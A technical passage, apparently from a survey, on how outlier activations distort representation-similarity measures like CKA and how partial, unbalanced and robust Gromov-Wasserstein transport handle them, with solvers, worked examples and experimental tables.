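A comparison of languages within single models shows this effect at nearly full strength. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent negation. For each of four languages, they averaged the difference between a model's activations for negated sentences and for the same sentences without the negation, which gave one "negation direction" per language. They then compared these directions by cosine similarity, with and without the coordinate that had the largest values.

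| Model | Largest coordinate relative to the median | Its share of the squared length | Similarity with it | Similarity without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 525× | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,093× | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,198× | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54× | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166× | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
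| Llama-3.1-8B | 38× | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

With the coordinate included, the two larger Gemma models appear to represent negation almost identically in every language, and the smallest much less consistently. Without it, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68. The arithmetic above explains the inflated scores, since a shared coordinate with 90 percent of the squared length raises a similarity of 0.643 to about 0.964. In Gemma-3-1B, the same kind of coordinate lowers the similarity because it is large in some languages' directions and nearly absent from others.

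The team also tested whether the coordinate is involved in negation. Adding a negation direction to a model's activations while it translates can make it negate a sentence, and subtracting the direction can remove a negation. Zeroing the direction's extreme coordinate, which determined most of the similarity score, changed the success rate of these interventions by less than one percentage point on average. The experiment compares directions within one model, not two networks' clouds, so it does not measure how much a GW distance would change.

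Removing extreme values from a stored copy of the activations is safer than removing them from the running model. When Raman and colleagues zeroed the values in a running Llama-3.1-8B just after the final linear map of the block that creates them, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) rose from 6.9 to above 21,000. Zeroing them inside the block, before that map, raised it only to 7.1.

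Researchers disagree about whether future models could do without these values. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested the idea that they arise because a transformer uses the same vector as both scratchpad and answer. Vemula trained small models (160 and 290 million parameters) that keep the answer in a separate, protected vector, and the extreme coordinate reappeared there. In the larger model, it was 7 times the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in a standard transformer, but it was more concentrated on the first token.

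Vemula concludes that the network needs such a coordinate. But QK-normalization, a known change to the attention mechanism, reduced the ratio just as much and nearly removed the coordinate from the first token, without noticeably worsening the model's predictions. At least at this scale, a model doesn't seem to need an extreme first token.

### How other measures react to outliers

Outliers can distort CKA as well. In large image classifiers, CKA had shown long runs of consecutive layers that looked almost identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced this pattern to a small group of images with unusually long activation vectors. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture but a different random initialization. Leaving the 10 percent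 most dominant images out of the comparison removed the pattern in all three networks examined, and in one network leaving out 1 percent was enough.

Outliers can therefore raise or lower CKA similarity. They raise it between neighbouring layers of one network, because these layers share the same dominant images, and can lower it between two separately trained networks, because their dominant images can differ.

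Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how low the score can fall. Take a cloud of n activations and an exact copy, and move one point x of the copy further and further away. Linear CKA between the two then approaches

(1 / (n − 1)) · (‖x‖² / mean squared length) · √D,

where lengths are measured from the centre of the original cloud and D is the effective number of dimensions over which it spreads. If n = 10,000, D = 100 and x originally had a typical length, the limit is 0.001. Two clouds that agree on 9,999 of 10,000 points would look completely unrelated. Davari and colleagues add that the next layer may ignore such a shift entirely if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, so a network can behave exactly as before while its CKA score collapses.

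Soares and colleagues ran a similar test on several measures. They compared a cloud of points with a copy in which they had moved 2 percent of the points in random directions, and gradually increased the distance moved. They did this for a cloud of 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions and for a cloud of 10,000 vision transformer activations, one for each image in the CIFAR-10 validation set. The table gives the results for large moves in the first cloud. The second cloud gave similar results.

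| Measure | Score after large moves (1 for an exact copy) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Near 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, by dot product | Near 0 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, by Euclidean distance | Near 1 |
| SVCCA and PWCCA, two variants of CCA | Noticeably lower, but well above CKA |
| TSI | About 0.94 |
| QSI | About 0.92 |

The two ordinal measures resist outliers because they count comparisons and weight them equally. With 20 outliers among 1,000 points, 94.1 percent of triplets and 92.2 percent of quadruplets contain no outlier. Those comparisons agree perfectly in this test, so neither index can fall below its respective percentage, no matter how far the outliers move.

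The collapse of the neighbour score is more surprising, since moving one point should change only a few lists of neighbours. Soares and colleagues attribute it to the common practice of defining a point's nearest neighbours as those with the largest dot products. A very long vector has a large positive dot product with many other points, so it enters their lists. With 20 outliers in random directions, about ten will have a positive dot product with any given point, which is enough to fill its list of ten neighbours. Using Euclidean distance instead prevents this in both clouds, although Soares and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to do so in general.

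The test did not include GW, but we can estimate the result for plain distances and p = 2. If the outliers move by ten times the cloud's average distance, the root mean square distance rises by a factor of about 2.2, so by Mémoli's lower limit the GW distance is at least 1.2 times the average distance. The known pairing gives an upper limit of about 1.8 times the average distance. If the outliers move by 100 times the average distance, the two limits are about 19.0 and 19.8 times that average. Judged by GW distance, the two clouds would thus look drastically different even though 98 percent of their points are identical.

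## How does partial transport leave some activations unmatched?

A partial matching pairs only a chosen share s of each network's mass and leaves the rest, ε = 1 − s, unmatched, so not every outlier needs a partner. The objective function stays the same, but more tables qualify as matchings.

### The rules for a partial matching

Let aᵢ and bⱼ be the masses of the points in the two networks. A table T without negative entries is a partial matching if

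Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ for every i,  Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j,  and Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ = s.

In a full matching, the first two conditions hold with equality and s = 1. Without the third condition, the empty table would always have the lowest cost, 0. With p = 2, the partial GW distance is the square root of the lowest cost(T) among the allowed tables.

The optimisation determines which mass to leave unmatched, so outliers do not need to be labelled separately. If a row of the transport plan sums to less than its point's mass, that point is partly or wholly unmatched. Whether a point is matched depends on whether its distances to other points have counterparts in the other network, not on how far it lies from the rest of its cloud. A partial matching can keep the first token with little distortion if both networks place it at the same extreme distance, and it can leave out an activation in the middle of the cloud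 if the other network represents that input differently.

Gong and colleagues prove that the partial distance is 0 exactly when a distance-preserving map can bring one cloud to within ε of the other in total variation distance. With ε = 0.01, two networks that agree on 99 percent of their inputs are therefore at distance 0, even if they treat the other 1 percent differently. For the same reason, the partial distance with a fixed ε can violate the triangle inequality.

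Trimming also lowers the distance automatically, because fewer pairs contribute to the cost. If we shrink every entry of a full matching by 10 percent, the cost falls by 19 percent, whichever points are outliers. A lower distance after trimming is therefore not, by itself, evidence that trimming removed an outlier.

### The four-point example with less mass

In the four-point example, both networks contain the same 3-4-5 triangle, and every point has mass 1/4. The fourth input is point 4 in network A, an outlier at distance 100, and point d in network B, an ordinary point at distance 2.5. The best full matching pairs the outlier with point a and gets at least two of the other three pairs wrong.

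If we keep three quarters of the mass, the matching 1-b, 2-c, 3-a has no distortion and therefore a cost of 0. No other matching of this mass has a cost of 0. Matching point 4 would add distortion because no distance in network B equals 100, and the triangle formed by points 1, 2 and 3 fits a, b and c in only one way. Splitting a point between two partners would also add distortion, because the partners are some distance apart while the point is at distance 0 from itself.

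The table shows what happens with other trimmed fractions.

| Trimmed fraction ε | Lowest cost | What the matching looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,469 | 4-a and 2-d, with 1 and 3 sent to b and c |
| 0.1 | 2,031 to 2,082 | The outlier still carries at least 0.15 of the mass |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1-b, 2-c, 3-a |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1-b, 2-c, 3-a, with some of their mass unmatched |
| 0.5 | 0 | Several solutions, some with every pair wrong |
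| 0.75 | 0 | Any single pair, including pairs with the outlier |

With ε = 0.1, too little mass can stay unmatched to exclude the outlier entirely. The plan must match 0.9 of the mass, and points 1, 2 and 3 carry only 0.75, so the outlier has to supply the other 0.15. The matching also stays wrong. The objective is 2,139 if the correct pairs are kept and the outlier's 0.15 goes to d. It falls to 2,082 if the outlier's 0.15 goes to a, point 2 is matched to d, and the other two points are matched to b and c.

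With ε = 0.5, two points can carry all the remaining mass, leaving only one distance to compare. The pair 1 and 2, which are 3 apart, fits b and c in either order. The same is true of the other two sides of the triangle, which gives six one-to-one matchings with a cost of 0. Three of them match both points correctly, and the other three match neither correctly. With ε = 0.75, a single point can carry all the remaining mass, leaving no distances to compare, so even the outlier can re-enter the matching at a cost of 0.

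Trimming is less of a problem with a cloud of 1,000 activations, because removing 20 percent still leaves 800 points and about 320,000 distances. But even when ε is exactly right, trimming can leave ordinary activations unmatched. Point d is one of these, and it stays unmatched only because its partner is an outlier. Choosing ε from the data when the number of outliers is unknown is a separate problem.

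### The Frank-Wolfe algorithm for a fixed share

*Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Chapel, Alaya and Gasso, 2020) adapts the conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe, to partial matchings. Each step works as in the full problem, except that the matchings are partial, with total mass s. The step uses the current matching T to compute a cost Pᵢⱼ for every possible pair, finds the matching S with the lowest total cost, and moves from T towards S by the fraction α that minimizes the Gromov-Wasserstein objective (the line search).

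Standard transport solvers require every row and column to have a fixed sum, so they can't find S directly. Chapel and colleagues restore the fixed sums by adding a dummy point of mass ε to each network. Real points can send mass to a dummy at a constant transport cost, set to 0 in the paper's experiments. Matching the two dummies to each other has a higher cost than matching any real pair, so the solver never does it. Each dummy therefore takes exactly ε of mass from the other network's real points, which leaves 1 − ε for the real pairs. Deleting the dummy row and column gives S.

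Here are the distortion values for the four-point example with ε = 0.25, starting from a table that spreads a mass of 0.75 evenly over its 16 cells.

| | a | b | c | d | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,773.80 | 1,782.61 | 1,791.05 | 1,808.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,773.19 | 1,781.91 | 1,790.25 | 1,807.97 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,774.03 | 1,782.94 | 1,791.47 | 1,809.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 5,310.42 | 5,337.23 | 5,363.67 | 5,417.58 | 0 |
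| Dummy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

Point 4's matching cost is about three times that of any other point, so its mass goes to the dummy. Column d has the highest cost, so d receives the other dummy's mass. Among the remaining points, the matching 1-b, 2-c, 3-a has the lowest total cost, and the line search chooses α = 1. The cost falls from 2,011 to 0 in one step. Starting from the same even spread, the solver for the full problem got all four pairs wrong.

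However, the next-best totals are only 0.09 higher, because the starting table still includes the outlier, which adds nearly the same large amount to the entry for every ordinary pair. An exact transport solver can resolve this difference, but an entropic one would need a very low temperature.

With Euclidean distances, the objective is concave along the line between two full matchings, so the line search's best α is always 0 or 1. This guarantee assumes that both matchings have the same row and column sums, but partial matchings can have different ones. The best α can then lie between 0 and 1, and the solver may finish with some points only partly matched.

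Dummy points work in the search for S because a transport problem assigns each pair a cost that doesn't depend on the other pairs. Chapel and colleagues show that adding dummy points directly to the GW problem fails. Each dummy would need a distance to every real point, and the cost would combine these distances with those of all the other matched pairs, so the dummies would not be guaranteed to absorb the right amount of mass.

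### Starting points, convergence and cost per step

The solver can still stop at a poor local minimum, so Chapel and colleagues tried several starting points and kept the result with the lowest objective value. If both clouds share coordinates, one natural starting point is the solution of the ordinary partial transport problem. Otherwise, Chapel and colleagues divide one cloud into two groups, one with mass s, and start from a matching of that group. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025), which compares solvers for GW and related problems, also reports that using several starting points gave more accurate alignments.

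Chapel and colleagues measure progress with the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is, up to a constant factor, how much the objective's linear approximation at T falls when S replaces T. A gap of 0 means that T is a stationary point. They prove that the smallest gap reached in K steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K, so making the bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many steps.

Each step takes about as much computation as in the full problem, because the dummy points add only one row and one column. The Python Optimal Transport library includes a solver by Chapel, Vincent-Cuaz and Bai (*Source code for ot.gromov._partial*) that by default uses one dummy point per network and runs for at most 10,000 steps.

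### Finding a class without labels for the rest

Chapel and colleagues tested the algorithm on positive-unlabeled learning, which uses labelled examples of one class to find its other members in an unlabelled mixture. One test used 100 labelled images and 100 unlabelled ones, 10 of which belonged to the class. The unlabelled images had a total mass of 1 and the labelled images 0.1, so the method had to match all the labelled images and leave 90 percent of the unlabelled mass unmatched.

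The method selects 10 of the 100 unlabelled images. Selecting 10 at random would classify 82 percent of the images correctly on average, which is the baseline for the method's accuracy. Each wrong selection causes two errors, one for the image selected and one for the image missed, so we can also calculate the number of correct selections from the accuracy. The table gives this number for images represented by a neural network's 4,096-dimensional activations. The labelled images all came from the Caltech collection.

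| Unlabelled images from | Ordinary partial transport | Selections right | Partial GW | Selections right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 94.0% | 70% | 86.4% | 32% |
| Amazon | 80.2% | 1% | 89.2% | 46% |
| Webcam | 80.2% | 1% | 89.2% | 46% |
| DSLR camera | 80.8% | 4% | 94.2% | 71% |

When both sets come from the same collection, their coordinates are comparable and ordinary partial transport does better than partial GW. When the collections differ in lighting and camera angle, ordinary partial transport selects almost no correct images, while partial GW still finds about half or more.

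Another test matched these activations with hand-designed image features that had 800 entries, so ordinary transport was impossible. Partial GW scored between 87.0 and 97.4 percent when the labelled images had the hand-designed features, but only 82.8 to 85.0 percent in the opposite direction, barely above chance. In all these tests, Chapel and colleagues gave the method the true share of the class.

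### A price instead of a fixed share

Bai, Diaz Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Metric*, don't fix the matched share in advance. They charge a price λ for unmatched mass and let the optimisation decide how much to match. If both networks have total mass 1 and T matches a share s, their objective for p = 2 is

J(T) = cost(T) + 2λ(1 − s²).

The penalty for unmatched mass applies to pairs of points, because GW compares pairs. If a share s of the mass is matched, a share s² of the pairs lies entirely within it, and the other 1 − s² involves some unmatched mass. Leaving 1 percent of the mass unmatched therefore penalizes about 2 percent of the pairs in each network.

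To see when a match is worth dropping, note that s² is the sum of all the products TᵢⱼTₖₗ. We can therefore move the penalty inside the sum:

J(T) = 2λ + Σᵢⱼₖₗ [(Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² − 2λ] Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ.

A pair of matches now lowers the objective if its squared distortion is below 2λ and raises it if the distortion is above 2λ. Removing a small mass δ from the match between i and j changes J by about −2δ(Pᵢⱼ − 2λs). This lowers J when Pᵢⱼ/s, the average squared distortion between this match and all the matched mass, exceeds 2λ.

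Bai and colleagues state a stricter rule, that partial transport will drop one of two matches if the squared distortion between them is 2λ or more. This is a useful rough guide but does not hold exactly. A point with one badly distorted distance and 998 accurate ones has a low average distortion, so keeping it lowers the objective.

In the four-point example, the objective is 0.875λ for the correct matching without the outlier and 3,469 for the best full matching, so leaving out the outlier is better for any λ below about 3,965. Even a very low λ does not trim the other three points, because they match without distortion. With real activations, distances never agree exactly across the two networks, so too low a λ would discard ordinary points as well.

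Bai and colleagues prove that every solution of the penalized problem also solves the fixed-share problem for the share it matches. But a solution of the fixed-share problem may not solve the penalized problem for any λ. In the four-point example, no λ gives a matched share of 0.9 or 0.5, although either share can be fixed in advance.

### Why the penalized distance is a metric

Bai and colleagues prove that the p-th root of the lowest penalized objective is a metric. It equals 0 only if the two clouds have the same total mass and the same geometry, and it obeys the triangle inequality.

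The proof turns the problem into one with full matchings. It adds auxiliary points to each network to absorb the unmatched mass and places them at an infinite distance from everything. The distortion between a finite and an infinite distance is set to λ, and the distortion between two infinite distances is set to 0. Two full matchings can then be joined through a third network, as in Mémoli's proof for the ordinary GW distance. The triangle inequality would fail only if a real pair in each outer network were joined through an auxiliary point in the middle one. Giving each network its own auxiliary points prevents this combination from carrying any mass.

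The two versions give different results for three nested clouds of 1,000, 800 and 400 points, in which every point has mass 1/1,000. If we fix the matched mass at 0.4, the distance between any two clouds is 0, since the 400 shared points match perfectly. With λ = 10, the penalized objective is 3.6 between the two largest clouds, 4.8 between the two smallest, and 8.4 between the largest and the smallest.

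### Two solvers for the penalized problem

Bai and colleagues' main solver follows the same steps as Chapel and colleagues' but subtracts 2λs from every transport cost. It then matches mass only between points whose resulting cost is negative. Points with no such match can be left out of the transport step, which saves time.

Bai and colleagues' alternative solver adds a dummy point to each network. This works because the total matched mass is free, but it fails when the matched share is fixed. Each combination of two real matches contributes its squared distortion minus 2λ, and any combination that involves a dummy contributes 0. The solver runs on the enlarged networks and then removes the dummies. Bai and colleagues show that their two solvers are mathematically equivalent, and the solvers took similar amounts of time.

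Setting a penalty λ for unmatched mass can leave every point unmatched, a risk that fixing the matched share avoids. In the four-point example, with the full mass spread evenly at the start, the outlier raises the distortion computed for every ordinary pair to about 2,400. For λ between about 1,200 and 3,500, the first step drops the outlier and finds the correct matching. But for λ = 1,000, the solver subtracts only 2,000 from each pair's distortion, so every result is positive and it drops all the points. It then stops with nothing matched and J at 2,000, although the correct matching would have given 875.

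Bai and colleagues offer two guidelines for λ. If both clouds contain outliers, 2λ should lie above the squared distortions typical of clean points and below those that the outliers cause. If only one cloud has outliers, λ can be very large. The second guideline requires the outliers to add mass to their cloud, so that the lighter, clean cloud can be fully matched while the outliers are left over. When two networks process the same inputs, their activation clouds have equal mass, so a very large λ restores full GW matching, which includes the outliers.

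### Bai and colleagues' experiments

Bai and colleagues tested the matching directly on clouds of 200 points, adding 40 outliers to one cloud in each pair. In one test both clouds were flat, and in the other they matched a circle to a sphere. Full GW matched all the outliers, while both partial versions matched none and paired the clean points one-to-one. Unbalanced GW, which penalizes changes in mass differently, split mass between points and matched some of the outliers. The outliers added mass in this test, and the fixed-share version was set to keep exactly the mass of the clean cloud, so its setting in effect encoded the number of outliers.

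A shape-recognition experiment tested the distance by training a classifier on the distances between all pairs of shapes in a collection. The classes came in pairs in which one shape forms part of the other, such as a rectangle and a house.

| | Full GW | Partial, fixed share | Unbalanced GW | Partial, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 160 shapes in 8 classes | 98.1% | 23.8% | 89.4% | 96.3% |
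| Accuracy, 120 shapes in 6 classes | 80.8% | 25.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Time, 160 shapes | 49 s | 49 s | 1,484 s | 36 s |
| Time, 120 shapes | 137 s | 94 s | 520 s | 79 s |

The fixed-share version did poorly because Bai and colleagues set the matched mass to that of the smaller shape. A rectangle then fits inside a house with almost no distortion, and the unmatched roof adds nothing to the distance. The penalized version adds a penalty for the roof. These shapes contained no outliers, so the results are stronger evidence for the metric property than for robustness.

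In a third experiment, Bai and colleagues computed intermediate shapes between two point clouds after adding 5 or 10 percent noise points to one of them. When the noise lay in a separate region, full GW visibly distorted the proportions of the intermediate shapes, but the penalized version kept them natural. When the noise was spread over a large region that included the shape, the two methods performed similarly.

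The experiment closest to matching two networks used autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. Bai and colleagues trained one on the handwritten digits of MNIST and another on the characters of EMNIST, then repeated the positive-unlabeled task across the two. They used 1,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points. Because 20 percent of the unlabelled points belonged to the class, a random selection would have an accuracy of 68 percent. Both partial versions reached 94 percent from MNIST to EMNIST and 97 percent in the other direction, so about 85 and 93 percent of their selections were right. The two versions scored the same because Bai and colleagues chose λ large enough to force the same matched mass.

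Part of this success comes from the simple initial matching, which is based on each point's average distance to its own cloud and already scored 75 to 78 percent. Bai and colleagues also always took the full step instead of using a line search, to avoid stopping at local minima. On small sets of photographs with two different kinds of features, the penalized version scored between 62.7 and 83.7 percent, often close to chance.

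With 2,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled points, the penalized solver took 104 to 234 seconds from such a start, while unbalanced GW took roughly 1,400 to 1,600 seconds.

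## How do unbalanced and other robust versions differ from partial transport?

Partial transport can reduce a point's weight but not increase it. Other robust versions let a point gain weight, change the weights before the matching starts, or keep the full matching and limit how much a single bad distance can contribute.

### Unbalanced GW

Séjourné, Vialard and Peyré (2020), in *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance*, no longer require the rows and columns of the matching to have fixed sums. They charge for departures from the given masses instead. For p = 2, their objective is

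cost(T) + ρ·D(u, a) + ρ·D(v, b),

where a and b are the given masses, u and v are the row and column sums of T, and ρ is the penalty weight. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence computed over pairs of points. If the matched mass is m, then D(u, a) = 2m Σᵢ uᵢ log(uᵢ/aᵢ) + 1 − m². A very large ρ restores the full GW problem.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that, wherever the best matching sends mass from i to j, the product (uᵢ/aᵢ)(vⱼ/bⱼ) is proportional to exp(−Δᵢⱼ/ρ), where Δᵢⱼ is the average squared distortion between this match and all the matched mass. The penalty therefore lowers a distant point's weight gradually as its distortion grows, but never to zero.

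In the earlier example, one network's activations all coincide, and so do the other's except for 1 percent at distance D. With ρ = 100, the outliers keep about 37 percent of their weight relative to the ordinary points at D = 10, 2 percent at D = 20, and 0.01 percent at D = 30. The full GW objective reaches 198 at D = 100, but the unbalanced objective never exceeds 2, its value when the matching ignores the outliers. That matching lowers the first network's mass from 1 to 0.995 and raises the mass of the second's ordinary points from 0.99 to 0.995, an increase that partial transport does not allow.

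Unbalanced GW can produce wrong matches because it can add weight to points. In the four-point example, partial transport with ε = 0.25 leaves both the outlier and its true partner d unmatched. Unbalanced GW comes close to this at ρ = 0.5, where d keeps about 0.3 percent of its weight. At ρ = 100, the outlier still drops out, but the penalty for leaving d out is now larger than the distortion from matching it badly. Points 1, 2 and 3 therefore gain extra weight that is matched to d, and d ends up about as heavily matched as a, b and c. A suitable ρ must therefore be small compared with the distortion of wrong matches among ordinary points, which is far below the distortion an outlier causes. It must also be large compared with the noise in the correct matches, or those lose weight too.

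### The alternating solver

The objective multiplies T by itself, which makes it hard to minimise. Séjourné and colleagues replace the two copies of T with two separate matchings, T and S, and update them in turn. With S fixed, finding T is an unbalanced version of ordinary entropic transport:

1. Start both matchings from the spread-out table.
2. Use the current matching to compute a price for every pair, as in the standard entropic solver, plus a constant that accounts for the penalties.
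3. Run Sinkhorn steps with a weaker correction. Where the balanced algorithm multiplies a row by the factor that restores its sum, this one raises that factor to the power ρ/(ρ + τ), where τ is the temperature.
4. Rescale the new matching so that T and S have the same total mass, and return to step 2.

Because T and S may differ, the solver works on a relaxed problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the entropic unbalanced objective. Kong and colleagues consider this a weakness of the method. However, Séjourné and colleagues prove that the two minima are equal for a class of distances that includes Euclidean and spherical ones, so the objection matters little for activations compared by Euclidean distance. For other distances, such as path lengths in a graph, it is not known whether the minima are equal, and the solver sometimes reached spurious minima at low temperatures. Even for Euclidean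 distances, the solver may stop at a local minimum, so the value it returns is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

Computing each cost matrix takes about as much time and memory as in the standard entropic solver, which Séjourné and colleagues consider practical up to about 10,000 points. They prove that the unbalanced objective without the entropic term is 0 only for clouds with the same geometry and masses. To get the triangle inequality, they construct a second, "conic" distance, which treats a point's mass as an extra coordinate. This distance is a true metric and never exceeds the unbalanced objective, but it takes so much computation that they calculated it only for clouds of a few points.

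### How much depends on the penalty weight

Séjourné and colleagues repeated Chapel and colleagues' positive-unlabeled task, which requires finding the members of a class among unlabelled images. Fourteen of their tests matched two different kinds of image features. They used a separate penalty weight for each side and chose both weights on validation data, either for each test or once for all tests. The table gives average accuracies over the 14 tests.

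| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.0% |
| Starting point of the unbalanced solver | 78.0% |
| Partial GW, fixed share | 79.7% |
| Unbalanced GW, weights chosen for each test | 81.5% |
| Unbalanced GW, one pair of weights for all tests | 79.1% |

The advantage over partial GW disappears when all the tests must use the same weights. In the most sensitive test, accuracy fell from 83.3 to 61.1 percent, below the 68 percent expected from random selection. Choosing weights for each test also requires labelled validation data, which a researcher aligning two networks blindly does not have.

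Partial GW also scored lower when Séjourné and colleagues repeated the experiment. According to them, Chapel and colleagues had reported results from whichever starting point gave the best accuracy, which requires the hidden labels. Séjourné and colleagues chose the starting point by its objective value instead. In the eight tests where 10 percent of the unlabelled images belonged to the class, partial GW then scored 85.1 to 91.1 percent when the labelled images had hand-designed features, and 80.8 to 81.3 percent in the opposite direction. Random selection scores 82 percent in these tests.

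Thual and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Individual Brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein*, apply a related method to real, noisy brain scans, matching locations on the cortical surfaces of different people. The "fused" objective combines an ordinary transport cost, which compares how two locations respond to the same stimuli, with a GW cost, which penalizes changes in distances along the cortex. The unbalanced penalties allow for functional areas that are larger in one person than in another. The alignment increased the correlation between people's brain activity on scans not used to fit it. However, shared stimuli give the method a direct cost between locations, so its success is little evidence that matching by distances alone would work.

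### Reweighting before matching

Kong and colleagues' robust GW lets the solver replace the first network's masses a with new masses α, provided that the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ/αᵢ) is at most r. The second network's masses b can change to β in the same way. The solver then matches α with β using penalties like those of unbalanced GW, except that the divergence is computed over single points instead of pairs of points.

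The sum grows without limit as any αᵢ approaches 0, so the first step can shrink a point's weight but not reduce it to zero. If outliers make up 1 percent of the mass, shrinking their weight tenfold requires a radius of about 0.014, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.02 to the radius. The penalties in the second step can then reduce the outliers' weight further.

Kong and colleagues prove a bound for Huber contamination with an outlier fraction ε. The robust value is at most the squared GW distance between the clean networks plus, for each network,

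max(0, ε − r/K) · ρK′,

where K is the divergence of the outlier distribution from the clean one and K′ is the divergence in the opposite direction. The extra term vanishes if r is at least εK. Choosing such a radius requires knowing how many outliers there are and how much they differ from the clean data.

It can also require a very large radius r. If the clean data follow a standard normal distribution and the outliers follow the same distribution shifted by D, then K = D²/2. At 1 percent contamination, r must be 0.5 for D = 10 and 50 for D = 100. If the outliers lie where the clean distribution has no mass, K is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound.

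A simpler argument covers that case. The matching that is best for the clean data and ignores the outliers has a penalty of at most ρ·log(1/(1 − ε′)) for each network, where ε′ is the share of mass the outliers still hold after reweighting. At 1 percent contamination, this bound is about 0.01ρ even with r = 0, wherever the outliers lie. The corresponding term for unbalanced GW is about 0.02ρ. Kong and colleagues correctly object that the unbalanced term cannot be removed unless ρ is 0, but it is small at low contamination.

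All these bounds limit only how far outliers can raise the value. A radius that is too large can push the value well below the clean distance, so two different networks may look alike. Kong and colleagues also leave open whether their method recovers the correct matching.

Their solver updates T, α and β in turn. It updates T with unbalanced Sinkhorn steps and sets α to a weighted average of T's row sums, the previous α and the original masses. They prove that the solver's limit points are critical points, but these may be poor local solutions.

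### Matching part of a graph to the whole

Kong and colleagues tested robust GW by matching half of a graph's nodes to the full graph. The entries of A and B were 1 for pairs of connected nodes and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of nodes matched correctly and, for the protein graphs, the running time.

| Method | Synthetic graphs | Proteins | Enzymes | Time, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
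| Full GW, conditional gradient | 2.3% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 27 s |
| Full GW, most accurate solver tested | 48.9% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 122 s |
| Partial GW, fixed share | 2.3% | 13.9% | 11.4% | 545 s |
| Unbalanced GW | 89.9% | 25.7% | 43.7% | 4,027 s |
| Robust GW | 94.4% | 53.3% | 63.4% | 835 s |

Partial GW's low scores are surprising, because the true matching has no distortion when the matched share is one half. Either the solver stopped at a worse matching or it found a different one that also has no distortion. The second explanation is plausible, since any set of nodes with no connections among them can be matched to any other such set without distortion. Such coincidences are much less likely with real-valued distances between activations, so the ranking may not hold for neural networks.

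Kong and colleagues also tuned the three relaxed methods unequally, reporting the best result over 9 settings for partial GW, 15 for unbalanced GW and at least 20 for robust GW. The extra tuning is unlikely to explain all of robust GW's lead, because its accuracy on the enzyme graphs was stable for radii from 0.05 to 1. Kong and colleagues suggest a radius of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 0.1 as defaults.

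On a social network with 1,118 known user pairs, all methods started from a feature-based matching that ranked the right partner first for 4 percent of users. Robust GW raised this share to 75.6 percent and partial GW to 18.2 percent, while unbalanced GW lowered it to 0.09 percent. One solver for full GW reached 72.7 percent, so most of the gain on this dataset did not require a robust objective.

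The missing nodes in these tests are unmatched but not distant. Kong and colleagues tested distant outliers by matching a flat shape to a rotated copy, sampled at 300 and 400 points, with 50 outliers added to one side. Robust GW ignored the outliers and its value stayed near 0, while full, partial and unbalanced GW produced visibly wrong matches. Kong and colleagues also matched fragments of three-dimensional figures from the TOSCA collection to complete ones. In the plotted examples, robust GW improved on its starting point and did better than partial GW. Unbalanced GW was left out of this comparison because it was too slow.

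### Turning the trimmed fraction into the distance

In *Metric properties of partial and robust Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, Chhoa, Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2024) study how partial GW fails to be a metric and how to repair it. They describe trimming as reweighting. Keeping a share s of the mass is equivalent, after rescaling, to matching all the mass while letting any point's weight grow by a factor of up to 1/s.

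A stricter version, which also limits how far a weight can shrink, satisfies an approximate triangle inequality. With p = 2, suppose weights can change by a factor of up to 1.1 when we compare X with Y and Y with Z. If they can change by a factor of up to 1.21 when we compare X with Z, the distance from X to Z is at most 1.1 times the sum of the other two distances. The permitted reweighting therefore grows with each intermediate network.

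Their new distance removes the need to fix ε. As ε increases, the partial distance falls while the line kε rises, and the new distance is the value of ε at which they cross. The constant k sets how much distortion is equivalent to trimming a given share of the mass. In the four-point example with k = 1, the new distance is 0.25, the outlier's share of the mass, whether the outlier is 100 or 1,000 away. With k = 1,000 and the outlier 100 away, it is about 0.05, because such a large k allows most of the outlier's distortion to remain.

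Chhoa and colleagues prove that this distance is a metric. For finite p, a sequence of networks also converges under it exactly when it converges under ordinary GW. The triangle inequality makes the distance robust. If an adversary replaces 1 percent of a network's activations, the other 99 percent are unchanged, so the contaminated network is within 0.01 of the original. Its distance to any other network therefore changes by at most 0.01, however far away the replacements are. Chhoa and colleagues also state a version for Huber contamination that assumes the outliers fall where clean data already lie, but the argument for replacement does not need this assumption.

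The guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the scale runs only from 0 to 1. If a real difference between two networks moves the crossing by less than 0.01, 1 percent contamination can hide it. A smaller k gives such differences more weight, but k has to suit the size of the distances.

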